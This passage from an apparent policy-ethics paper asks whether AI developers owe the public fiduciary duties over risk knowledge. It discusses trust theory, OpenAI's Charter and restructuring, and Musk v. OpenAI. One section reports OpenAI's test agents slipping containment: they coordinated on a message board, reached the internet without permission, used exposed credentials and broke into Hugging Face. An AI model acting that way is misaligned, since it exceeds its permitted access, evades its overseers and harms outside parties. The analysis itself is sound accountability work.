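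Rein's findings cast some doubt on the premise that developers alone hold certain risk knowledge. He found weaknesses that the developer had apparently missed, in a system that no member of the public could have examined. So a company can have all the evidence and still need an outsider to interpret it. But Rein could test those systems only because Anthropic let him, and he tested only a subset of them. Outsiders who need a developer's permission may also not know what to ask for. For example, an institute may know about a model and request access to it, but not know about an experiment whose logs it would also want to see.

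### Employees as a source

Employees can also warn the public themselves. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, several of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies had substantial non-public information about the risks of their systems, only weak obligations to share some of it with governments, and none to share it with civil society. They said that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, they argued, because those laws protect people who report illegal activity, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

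The letter asked companies not to enforce agreements that stop staff from criticising them over risks, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. It also asked them not to retaliate against employees who went public after other routes had failed.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The danger need not involve a breach of the law, which addresses one of the letter's main complaints. However, the law protects only staff whose work is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, but they are not protected if they tell a journalist.

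Employees can disclose what a developer keeps private, so its control over its knowledge is less secure than it looks from outside. But they are a poor substitute for routine disclosure, since an employee must have seen the evidence, grasped its importance and been willing to risk their career. The most sensitive projects also tend to have the fewest potential witnesses. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026), only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the research model that was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

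### Who knew what about the Hugging Face intrusion

The attacker that Hugging Face was investigating in July 2026 was a large group of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking abilities and had meant to keep them off the internet. For several days, neither company knew that the attack came from OpenAI's agents. The dates below come mainly from Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

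| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents at OpenAI exchanged messages and used the internet without permission | An internal team at OpenAI noticed |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents | On-call staff looked into it and let the test continue |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal service, which OpenAI repaired before resuming its tests | The leaders of the response did not know that the agents had a message board |
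| 11–13 July | The agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, having detected and contained the intrusion, disclosed it | The public learned of an attack by AI agents, but not whose they were |
| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate activity on its own network | OpenAI found that its agents were responsible for that activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI and Hugging Face knew |
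| 21 July | OpenAI acknowledged its role | The public knew |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report | The public learned of the warning signs in May and June |

After the break-in at Hugging Face, its staff analysed more than 17,000 recorded events, identified which of its credentials the intruder had touched, and reported the matter to law enforcement. But they did not know which model powered the agents, or even whether it was commercial or open-weight. OpenAI made the connection and told them, though investigators might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI themselves.

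OpenAI discovered its connection to the Hugging Face break-in with help from the victim. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the break-in had affected its own data. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this first contact to 16 July, drawing on a talk that OpenAI staff gave at a security conference. He writes that on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some Hugging Face credentials it had found in its internal investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI realised only then that it was looking at the same incident.

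Between 13 and 20 July, the premise that developers alone hold knowledge of AI risk was false, because the victim, Hugging Face, knew about the attack and the developer, OpenAI, did not. Each company held part of the explanation, and neither could have completed it as quickly alone. The premise fits May and June much better, when people at OpenAI had seen agents getting around their restrictions and Hugging Face had no reason to suspect that such agents existed.

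Even inside OpenAI, though, the knowledge did not reach everyone who needed it. A team had seen the agents' messages in May, and on-call staff had traced the June alert to the same message board, yet the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A duty of candour would have done little to help Hugging Face on 12 July, because nobody at OpenAI knew what there was to disclose. A duty of care, which includes finding out what one should know, bears more directly on the missed signals. Candour might have helped in June, when OpenAI could have warned other companies that test agents were reaching the internet, though nobody could yet have named Hugging Face as a target.

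The public's dependence on OpenAI grew once the facts began to come out. When OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its role on 21 July, it described the more capable of the two models involved as a "pre-release model". A week later it said this was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. In the same update it said it was finding "a small number of cases" in which its models had used exposed credentials for accounts on other services. By late September, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), it had notified dozens of third parties and was still reviewing past activity. The later figure also covers milder problems, such as agents posting unwanted material on websites, so it does not show that the earlier statement was dishonest. Some of those third parties may well have first learned from OpenAI that they had been affected.

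Outsiders who sought more information had no evidence of their own to start from. CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for details and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI invited to investigate, received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, but only for an inquiry into the events of 7 to 13 July.

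### How far the dependence goes

The public depends almost entirely on developers to learn about unreleased models, internal use, raw reasoning records and near misses. The network test falls in this group. The public may also find out because an employee speaks up or an accident affects someone else's computers, but nobody can count on either.

The public depends partly on developers to learn how strong their internal safeguards are and what tests before release found. Institutes and research groups have shown that they can check a developer's claims, and sometimes find what it missed, if the developer gives them the means to do so. The public also depends partly on developers to understand accidents that harm people outside the company, since the victims will often know that something happened but not why. It depends on developers much less to learn what released models can do and how their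 safeguards fail. It depends on them least for open-weight models, though it still needs the developer to share any usage logs it has.

When a developer releases a model, outsiders can begin to learn what its staff already know about it, though perhaps too late for the warning to be useful. Outsiders would not have had that chance with the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI did not intend to release it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, writes that European reporting rules may not cover the model either. A developer that keeps its most capable models for internal use could therefore leave the public more dependent on it for knowledge of AI risk than a developer that sells them.

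Some of this dependence is unavoidable, because whoever trains a new model is the first to know anything about it. Companies add to it when they withhold their test methods, turn evaluators away or bind their staff to silence. Wan and colleagues conclude that the wide spread of scores in their index mainly reflects how much each company prioritizes transparency. If so, much of what the public cannot find out is due to companies' choices.

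The public's dependence on developers should probably count for more when the developers caused it. The savings bank that sold Swinton a termite-infested house had not stopped him from inspecting it. A seller who had nailed fresh boards over the damage would have had a much weaker defence, and a developer that blocks independent tests can hardly tell the public to look after itself. Yet the natural remedy is to let competent testers in, which would resolve this complaint without making the developer a trustee. A trustee's duty of loyalty, by contrast, remains even when the beneficiary can inspect all the accounts.

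Secrecy that protects the public is harder to judge. A developer does not wrong the public by withholding a working method for breaking into hospital networks. But the public has to rely on the developer to use that knowledge well, and cannot easily tell whether it is withholding something dangerous or something embarrassing. This puts the developer closer to a trustee's position than the seller of Swinton's house was. So the public's dependence may best support a duty of loyalty when the secrecy is justified, while secrecy for the company's own convenience is mainly a reason to require disclosure.

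## Does the public trust AI developers or merely rely on them?

People often say that fiduciaries have duties because others trust them. If so, the case for treating AI developers as fiduciaries may be weaker, because many people who rely on developers for knowledge of AI risk do not trust them. How much weaker depends on what trust is and whether someone can be a fiduciary without it.

### Trust, reliance and commitment

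The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguishes trust from reliance. Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. They relied on his habits, so if he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. In her view, to trust someone is to rely on their good will towards us, which leaves us open to harm if it runs out. People who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that later philosophers have mostly ignored the words "or at least let down". A friend who forgets to water your plants has let you down, but "betrayal" would be a strong word for it.

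Baier adds that we can go on relying on people after we stop trusting them. If someone has poisoned food at the only local shop, customers may have to keep buying there, but they can count on the shopkeeper to take precautions because he wants to protect his profits. An AI company's customers may similarly count on it to keep their files private because a leak would cost it business. This reliance makes sense as long as the company's interests match theirs. It makes much less sense for the secret network test, because publishing the result could delay a profitable release. To feel safe in that case, people would have to believe that the managers care about them even when doing so is expensive, which is close to what Baier means by good will.

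The 2014 account of trust by Katherine Hawley, another philosopher, does not mention good will. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* explains that you trust someone to do something if you believe she has a commitment to do it and you rely on her to follow through. You distrust her if you believe she has the commitment but don't rely on her to follow through. If she has no such commitment, neither attitude fits. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of a worker who regularly brings too much lunch. Her colleagues might rely on the leftovers, but she never committed to feeding them, so she doesn't break their trust if she eats everything one day.

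On Hawley's account, trust in an AI developer depends on what that developer has committed itself to, much as some legal theories make fiduciary duties depend on an undertaking. The commitment can be implicit, like a close friend's commitment to help in a crisis. People can trust or distrust a company to put safety before profit if it has promised to do so, but if it has made no explicit or implicit commitment, they can only predict what it will do.

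Hawley came to doubt that anyone can trust an organisation. *Trusting groups* (Bennett 2023) explains that she thought attitudes such as resentment fit people but not groups, a view Bennett partly shares. The public was angry with BP after its negligence killed 11 workers in the Deepwater Horizon disaster, but BP arguably cannot feel remorse, and its negligence was not a personal slight to the people who were angry. Bennett nevertheless thinks we can trust a group if we judge that it has made a commitment and is able to act on it. He contrasts this with mere reliance, as when a corrupt politician relies on weak courts to stay out of prison but doesn't trust them. So a company can break a commitment to the public, even if "betrayal" may be the wrong word for it.

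### Believing experts one cannot check

In *Epistemic Dependence*, John Hardwig (1985) argues that a layperson can have good reason to believe something without any evidence for it, if she has good reason to believe that an expert has the evidence. Hardwig believed in relativity although he had struggled with freshman calculus and could not read the physics. If he had insisted on thinking everything through for himself, he says, his beliefs would have been cruder and less reliable. He could check one expert by asking others, but then he would be depending on the others.

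Experts are in the same position. Hardwig describes a particle physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in it. We should therefore be wary of inferring fiduciary duty directly from epistemic dependence. If dependence were enough to create that duty, each physicist would be a fiduciary for the other 98 and for everyone who later relied on the article.

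Hardwig argues that laypeople should defer to experts, but that a layperson may reasonably refuse if the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, won't admit a mistake or is covering for colleagues. He thinks such suspicions matter more for laypeople than for other experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments. When a developer says its new model is safe, readers know that the company has a stake in the answer, because it wants to sell the model.

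A patient who doubts his doctor can ask another doctor. In a similar example from Bennett, townspeople who worry that a factory is polluting their water can take the company's word, read the evidence it gives to the regulator, or test the water themselves. With an unreleased AI model, the public usually has only the company's word. Someone who finds it unconvincing can suspend judgment, but she is exposed to the danger whatever she believes.

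People who use AI models may trust the developer, or they may rely on it the way the customers rely on the shopkeeper. A hospital patient who has never heard of the company does neither. St Andrews describes relying on someone as acting on the supposition that he will behave as expected, and this patient makes no suppositions about AI companies. He depends on the developer only in the sense that its decisions could hurt him. The public therefore includes some people who trust developers, some who rely on them without trust, and some who are merely exposed to what they do.

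### What Americans say about AI companies

Surveys give a rough idea of how many people trust the companies. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults between 17 and 23 February 2026 and found that 59% had "not too much" or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. Majorities of both Democrats (65%) and Republicans (53%) held this view, counting people who lean towards each party.

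In the same survey, 49% said they used AI chatbots, and 24% used them daily. The 59% with little or no confidence in the companies and the 49% who use chatbots add up to more than 100%, so at least 8% of adults belong to both groups. The true overlap is probably much larger. These people illustrate Baier's remark that "[w]e can still rely where we no longer trust."

In surveys with Bentley University, Gallup has asked a broader question about trust in all businesses that use AI, including, for example, a bank that has bought a chatbot for its website. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026. Among adults under 30, that share fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Across all ages, 31% had no trust at all, according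 to Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops*.

Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) gives AI companies a net trust score of −14 for using AI responsibly, where a negative score means that distrust outweighs trust. Large technology companies scored −18, news organisations −22 and social media −23. Respondents gave positive scores only to themselves, their families and their friends. So Americans' distrust of AI companies may partly reflect a general distrust of institutions.

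None of these questions was about developers' knowledge of AI risk. Someone could have little confidence in AI companies because she thinks they are greedy, or because she thinks they mean well but can't control what they build. Only the first reason is a doubt about good will in Baier's sense. The surveys also cover only Americans, while a dangerous model could harm people anywhere.

Still, the figures weaken the argument that developers owe the public loyalty because the public trusts them. Most Americans do not seem to trust them. The argument from exclusive knowledge does not depend on public trust, since a developer can have sole control of a test result whatever people think of the company. But judges who follow La Forest and look for trust and reliance would find less of both here.

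### Recreancy

The sociologist William Freudenburg's concept of *recreancy*, from *Risk and Recreancy* (1993), fits unwilling dependence better than the concept of betrayal does. Society depends on institutions to do certain jobs, and recreancy is their failure to do those jobs with enough vigour to merit the trust society places in them. Freudenburg points out that the risk of dying has fallen for more than a century, while people have come to depend much more on one another's specialised work. In *Risk, responsibility and recreancy* (2001), he suggests that specialisation may have caused both the fall in risk and the rise in public concern. Few people who live near a nuclear waste site could run it, or even tell whether someone else was running it well.

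Freudenburg thought that research on how people perceive risk had focused too much on the people and too little on the institutions managing the risks. He tested his approach with survey data about nuclear waste facilities and found that recreancy explained roughly three times as much of the variation in people's concern as their social background and ideology combined. This suggests that people worried about nuclear waste largely because they doubted the institutions that handled it. The result does not show whether those doubts were justified, or what the institutions owed anyone.

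The concept helps with cases such as the one in June, before the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue after an alert. They presumably had no ill will towards Hugging Face, and Hugging Face had not entrusted its security to them, so it would be odd to say that they betrayed it. It is more natural to ask whether the people responsible for the agents did their job with enough vigour. Someone who has always distrusted OpenAI, or who had never heard of it, can also ask this.

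Freudenburg's definition refers to the trust that society places in an institution, which may differ from what individuals think of it. A town can rely on an agency that most residents distrust to handle its waste. A harder problem is that the government gave the agency its job, while frontier developers mostly gave themselves the job of looking for dangers in their own models.

Recreancy is also closer to a breach of the duty of care than to disloyalty. A developer that fixes every danger in its models only because accidents are bad for business has still done its job with vigour. Like the ferry owner who put up her warning sign to win customers, it has protected people without being loyal to them.

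Later work on recreancy does use the word "fiduciary", but in a different sense. Harper and Weber's *Fiduciary Responsibility* (2023), which applies the idea to predictive policing in Los Angeles, uses the term for the public's perception that an institution acts with integrity. A trustee who steals from a beneficiary without arousing suspicion would score well on that measure, even though she has breached her duties.

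### Does a fiduciary have to be trusted?

In their introduction to the essay collection *Fiduciaries and Trust*, the legal scholars Paul Miller and Matthew Harding describe a widespread view that fiduciary relationships begin with personal trust. The view is most plausible for advisers. Andrew Gold, a contributor, argues that trust can give an adviser fair warning of his duties. An adviser who should have realised that a client was accepting his recommendations uncritically cannot complain that the duty of loyalty took him by surprise. Simms, the adviser with the undisclosed referral fees, is a good example.

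If every fiduciary duty required actual trust, a distrusted developer would owe such duties to few people. It might owe loyalty to a woman who believes its safety statements but not to her sceptical neighbour, although the same cyberattack could close the hospital they both use. It would owe loyalty to fewer people after each scandal, and to nobody if its reputation became bad enough. It would be strange if a company could escape the duty by losing the public's trust, since distrusted companies are the ones that most need to be bound by it.

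Gold himself says that trust is not essential to all fiduciary relationships, and ordinary trusts show why. Take the house that A left to B in trust for C, and suppose C is a baby. She can't trust anybody yet, but B must still manage the house for her benefit. Now suppose C is an adult who thinks B is a crook and demands to see the accounts every month. If B secretly lets a friend live in the house rent-free, he can hardly defend himself by saying that C never trusted him. B has his duties because A gave him the house on certain terms and he accepted them. This act is *entrustment*, and it differs from trust, which is an attitude.

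A defender of the first view could reply that A, at least, trusted B. But A may have chosen B reluctantly, as the only relative willing to take the job, and B would owe C just as much. Fiduciary relationships can also begin by legal decree, without anyone choosing the fiduciary out of trust. The philosopher Paul Faulkner, another contributor, tries to explain these cases by presuming that the beneficiary consents, because of a family bond and a strong trust in the fiduciary. This may work for a parent and child, but it is hard to see how it would work for a child and a stranger whom a court appoints as her guardian.

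Hawley's account helps explain why suspicion does not remove the duty. The suspicious C believes B has a commitment to manage the house for her but expects him to break it. She has a *right to rely* on him, even if doing so would be foolish. Similarly, people who distrust a developer's safety promises have not released the company from them.

Fiduciary duties may be most useful to suspicious people. Harding distinguishes trust in a person from confidence in a system, such as the courts. He thinks that strict enforcement of the rules against conflicts of interest gives beneficiaries more reason for confidence, which they can have even if they think the worst of the fiduciary. Miller argues that moderate distrust of government is desirable, because it tends to go with citizens actively holding officials to account. The public is less able to hold AI developers to account. It cannot vote their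 managers out, and in Pew's survey 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively.

So the second view is better, and polls about trust cannot rule out that developers are fiduciaries. But a defender of trusteeship still has to explain why the public has a right to rely on developers. Baier models trust on entrusting, in which one person leaves something she values in another's care and gives him some discretion over how to look after it. The public never entrusted its safety to developers in this way.

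Baier also warns that good will does not entitle people to take on more than others have entrusted to them. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has gone beyond his job, however kindly he meant it. A company that builds dangerous models and appoints itself to protect humanity from them might be making a similar mistake. Baier thinks that for trust to be proper, the trusted person should have had some chance to accept or refuse it. A developer can say it had no such chance if it has never offered to protect the public, but not if it has publicly promised to do so.

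## Did developers take on a duty when they promised to serve humanity?

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI appears to offer to protect the public: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." If fiduciary duties come from undertakings, as Edelman argues and Galambos v Perez suggests, that sentence might create the duty that the public's vulnerability did not. But the public never responded to the offer, and companies also make such statements to impress investors and recruits.

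### What the companies declared

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. The court's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), from Musk's later lawsuit against the company, quotes the founding documents. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) adds that the certificate of incorporation, which legally creates a company, "irrevocably dedicated" OpenAI's property to safe AI research. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter to two state attorneys general from critics of OpenAI's plans, collects several of the company's later statements. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), by the legal scholars Fried and Reiter, quotes the current certificates of OpenAI's business and of Anthropic.

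On Edelman's theory, the exact wording matters:

| Date | Where | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | OpenAI's certificate of incorporation | "not organized for the private gain of any person" |
| 2017 | Altman, in an interview | "The only people we want to be accountable to is humanity as a whole" |
| 2018 | OpenAI's Charter | "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" |
| 2019 | OpenAI's announcement of a for-profit arm | "we are committed—legally and personally—to our mission" |
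| 2023 | Altman, in testimony to Congress | "The Nonprofit's principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors" |
| 2025 | Certificate of OpenAI's business | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |
| 2026 | Anthropic's current certificate | "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" |

(OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.)

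Only the Charter and Altman's testimony use the language of fiduciary duty. In the Charter, OpenAI follows its sentence on fiduciary duty with a promise to "always diligently act to minimize conflicts of interest" among employees and stakeholders. A trustee owes more than this, since a trustee has to avoid such conflicts or get permission for them. The fiduciary duty also appears under the heading "Broadly distributed benefits", so OpenAI could argue that it concerns who gains from AGI, not test results. The Charter's closest reference to risk knowledge is a prediction that safety and security concerns will reduce OpenAI's publishing while "increasing the importance of sharing safety, policy, and standards research". That prediction would give an employee who had the network test some encouragement to share it, but it wouldn't instruct her to.

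Anthropic's certificate describes a purpose but does not settle whose interests come first when that purpose conflicts with profit. A reasonable reader would therefore probably infer less from it than from the Charter.

### What the law requires of their directors

Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation* under Delaware law, and so is OpenAI's business arm. These are for-profit companies, but as Fried and Reiter explain, section 362 of the state's corporation law requires their directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's stated public benefit. Neither the statute nor any court has explained how much weight each should get, so directors could give profit a third of the weight, or a fifth.

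Suppose the directors postpone the network-breaking model and a stockholder sues. Under section 365, the directors win if their decision was informed and disinterested, and if at least one person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve of it. The same rule would protect them if they released the model on schedule. While the company is unlisted, section 367 lets only stockholders who own at least 2% of the shares bring such lawsuits.

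The hospital whose records the model could reach has no right to sue over how the directors strike the balance. Section 365 provides that directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit or because the company's conduct affects them. A company can therefore state that its purpose is to serve humanity without giving anyone outside the company a legal claim to its directors' loyalty.

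Anthropic has added a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, with up to five trustees who hold no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. They appoint four of the company's seven directors, although some decisions may also need the votes of directors whom investors chose. The trust is legally a purpose trust, which serves a purpose instead of named beneficiaries, and its purposes include the stockholders' financial interests as well as the benefit of humanity. A large enough majority of stockholders can rewrite the trust without the trustees' consent, a power that Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch" and Anthropic calls a failsafe. The size of the majority required is not public. Some groups of stockholders can also go to court to enforce the trust, so investors have more control over it than the public does.

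In 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit created a for-profit arm to raise money, kept control of it and capped the investors' returns. In December 2024 the company proposed to remove the cap and end the nonprofit's control. Not for Private Gain, an open letter whose signatories included legal scholars and former OpenAI employees, urged the attorneys general of Delaware and California to stop the change. It argued that the nonprofit's directors owed the public a fiduciary duty that the attorneys general could enforce, and that nobody would owe the public one after the change. In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control.

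OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and appoints all its directors. Microsoft owns 27%, and employees and other investors own the rest. According to Fried and Reiter, the attorneys general also obtained these terms:

- On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and may not consider the stockholders' financial interests or any other interest.
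- Most of the company's directors must be independent of its management.
- The Foundation must keep a Safety and Security Committee, whose chair may not be a director of the company. The committee can require precautions or halt a release, even where the applicable risk thresholds would allow it.
- The attorneys general can apparently intervene if the Foundation appoints directors who act against the mission, or if the committee does not do its job.

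The rule that directors consider only the mission comes close to a duty of loyalty to the public. Directors deciding whether to release the network-breaking model may not consider the money a delay would cost. Anthropic's directors, who must balance the mission against other interests, are not under this rule. But the terms Fried and Reiter describe concern how insiders decide, and give outsiders no right to hear about the test. If the directors sincerely believed that secrecy served the mission, they could keep the result secret.

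### Musk v. OpenAI

In August 2024, Musk filed a lawsuit that looked like a chance to learn what legal force OpenAI's founding promises had. He had given the nonprofit about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, and he accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business. He claimed they had broken a *charitable trust*, a trust for a purpose that benefits the community, such as medical research. Such a trust requires an intention to create it, some property and a charitable purpose.

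OpenAI argued that Musk had made ordinary gifts for its general purposes, which do not create a trust. Musk answered that he had given the money on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring while the case went on, partly because she thought it was a "toss-up" whether a trust existed, as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports. Early in 2026 she sent the question to trial.

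OpenAI also argued that donors cannot enforce a charitable trust, but the judge disagreed. However, the judges in the older California case she relied on had wanted to protect charities from "harassing litigation" by the general public, so a donor could sue OpenAI but an ordinary citizen probably could not. In the same motion, OpenAI (2025) denied having any fiduciary relationship with Musk. This is consistent with the Charter, which mentions a duty to humanity and not to each donor, but it suggests that a duty to humanity may offer little to any particular person.

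In May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The judge adopted the finding two days later. The jurors were instructed to skip the remaining questions once they found that the claims were too late, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal article in Chinese. So nobody decided whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had breached it.

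Musk has said he will appeal. He asked the judge for a separate final judgment on these claims, which would let him appeal before the court deals with his remaining claims, mostly about competition. As of August 2026, she had not granted the request and he had not filed a notice of appeal.

A victory for Musk would not have settled what OpenAI owes the public, because his case rested on his own money and the conditions he said he had attached to it. Someone who has given OpenAI nothing can appeal only to its public declarations, and whether those bind OpenAI is a moral question.

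### Can a promise to everyone bind anyone?

People usually make promises to someone in particular. If I promise to drive you to the airport, I owe you the ride unless you decline it or later release me from the promise. Humanity can't accept a promise or release anyone from it, so perhaps OpenAI only announced what it intended to do.

Some commitments, however, bind without acceptance. In trust law, an uncle can make himself a trustee by declaring that he now holds his house for his niece, even if she does not know about the declaration or agree to it. The conditions for a charitable trust in Musk's case also do not include acceptance by the people who will benefit.

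The uncle must make clear that he is binding himself, and to what. If he announces at dinner that he will always look after his family, his niece has no claim on the house. To create a duty, the Charter must be just as clear about what the developer is binding itself to do.

There is fair evidence that OpenAI meant to bind itself. It told investors in its for-profit arm that its duty to the mission and the Charter's principles took precedence over making a profit, and that they would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Investors and employees signed agreements that the Charter came first, even if they lost their stake, and companies do not normally ask for such agreements if a statement is only a slogan. The Charter also makes one quite specific commitment. If a safety-conscious rival comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and help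 it, typically when the rival has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

It is less clear what OpenAI bound itself to do for humanity. Latsonas doubts that so broad a duty could constrain anyone. Managers could say they were serving humanity by publishing the network test, because it would help hospitals prepare, or by keeping it quiet, because that would avoid giving criminals ideas. And nobody takes an airline to be its passengers' trustee just because it advertises that their safety comes first.

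This objection fails because a duty of loyalty can leave wide discretion. An ordinary trustee, for example, can choose how to invest the beneficiary's money. Loyalty limits her reasons for acting more than her choices, and a broad duty can do the same. A manager who conceals the network test because a delayed launch would cost a billion dollars is not acting on any view of what is good for humanity. Unlike the developer, the airline has never asked its investors to sign a statement that passengers come before profits.

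OpenAI also gained from its claim to serve humanity. The court order records that Brockman told Musk the company's "biggest tool is the moral high ground". A company that has used this tool to attract donors and staff cannot easily dismiss its declarations as mere advertising. Brockman himself seems to have believed that such assurances carry moral weight. In November 2017 he wrote in his private notes that he could not say OpenAI was committed to remaining a nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose.) He was worrying about what he had told Musk, though, not about the Charter.

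Another argument is that a company should honor its declarations if it invited people to rely on them. Because of OpenAI's declarations, donors gave its nonprofit more than $130 million and researchers chose the company over other employers. In 2023 Altman told Congress that the company's unusual structure kept it focused on its mission, and some legislators may have felt less need to regulate it.

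This argument from *invited reliance* covers fewer people than the promise does. The hospital patient who has never heard of OpenAI has not relied on its Charter, unless his legislators relied on it for him, which would be hard to prove. The argument also supports a weaker duty. If I have led you to count on me, I may have to warn you before I stop, or compensate you for your losses, but I need not put your interests before mine from then on.

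So the promise is the better basis for loyalty, although it is a narrow one. It probably makes it wrong for OpenAI to hide a danger for profit, but it is too vague to establish a duty to publish every material result.

### Silence and withdrawal

If this duty rests on declarations, a developer that has made none does not owe it. That gives companies a reason to promise nothing, and exposes those that promised the most to the most blame. Promises normally bind only those who make them, just as only the parent who volunteers to coach the school team has to turn up on Saturdays. But unlike the other parents, a developer that promised nothing is still building something that could hurt people.

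A developer that never promised to serve humanity still has Goodin's duty to protect people, but it doesn't have to keep its commercial interests out of the decision. Even that requirement might apply if its conduct implies a promise. Suppose a company with no charter persuades legislators not to require independent tests by saying it will always put safety before sales. A reasonable person would take this as a commitment.

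Voluntary promises may also do the public little good if only some developers make them. Fried and Reiter predict that when one company gives up a lucrative project for the sake of its mission, companies without such restrictions will rush to take it up. This is a reason to impose the same duties on all developers by law, but it does not excuse those that have already made promises from keeping them.

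A company may also reconsider such a promise. In April 2026, Altman published *Our principles* (2026), a new statement of what guides OpenAI, which keeps the mission but omits the sentence about fiduciary duty. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) contrasts it with the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in August. Altman promises that OpenAI will be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", but does not mention the omission. It is therefore uncertain whether OpenAI has withdrawn its declaration.

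Normally the person who received a promise decides whether to release the one who made it. Humanity cannot release OpenAI, but it seems too strict to bind the company forever. Latsonas compares OpenAI to a friend who lectures everyone for years on the need to be vegan and then orders a steak. The friend may have learned something that changed his mind, and the others have no right to stop him. They would have a stronger complaint if he had spent those years collecting their money for a vegan charity.

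The rules for trustees suggest a middle course. A trustee can resign, but she can't keep the trust property. Likewise, a developer could withdraw its promise for the future if it did so openly and gave people time to adjust, but the promise would still cover what it learned while the promise was in force. Otherwise a company could discover that its model breaks into hospital networks, drop its promise, and then conceal the result.

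In 2019, OpenAI committed itself to its mission "[r]egardless of how the world evolves", which makes its own withdrawal harder to justify. Anthropic has retreated from a commitment more openly, so people who object to the change at least know about it. As Fried and Reiter note, it announced in February 2026 that it would no longer pause work on a dangerous model if a competitor had released a comparable or better one.

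Promises built into a company's legal structure are the hardest to withdraw. OpenAI could leave a sentence out of its principles on its own, but it needed the attorneys general's agreement to restructure, and they would not let it end the nonprofit's control.

### Guardians whom nobody chose

Fried and Reiter doubt that people who appoint themselves to protect humanity do it well, even when they are sincere. They call the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit and the trustees of Anthropic's trust "self-appointed mission guardians". Such guardians can override investors for the sake of the mission, and at OpenAI investors cannot dismiss them. And because benefiting humanity is such an open-ended goal, a company has no good way to reward them for pursuing it well. Critics usually worry that guardians will give in to investors. Fried and Reiter think they may also do too much, and damage both the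 investors and the mission. (Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes they discuss.)

Their main precedent is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to a board whose independent directors would choose their own successors and protect the company's social mission. For about twenty years the directors settled their disagreements with Unilever in private. Then in July 2021 the board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel, because it considered those sales contrary to the mission. The dispute cost Unilever billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company what it needed to sell the ice cream there permanently, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted.

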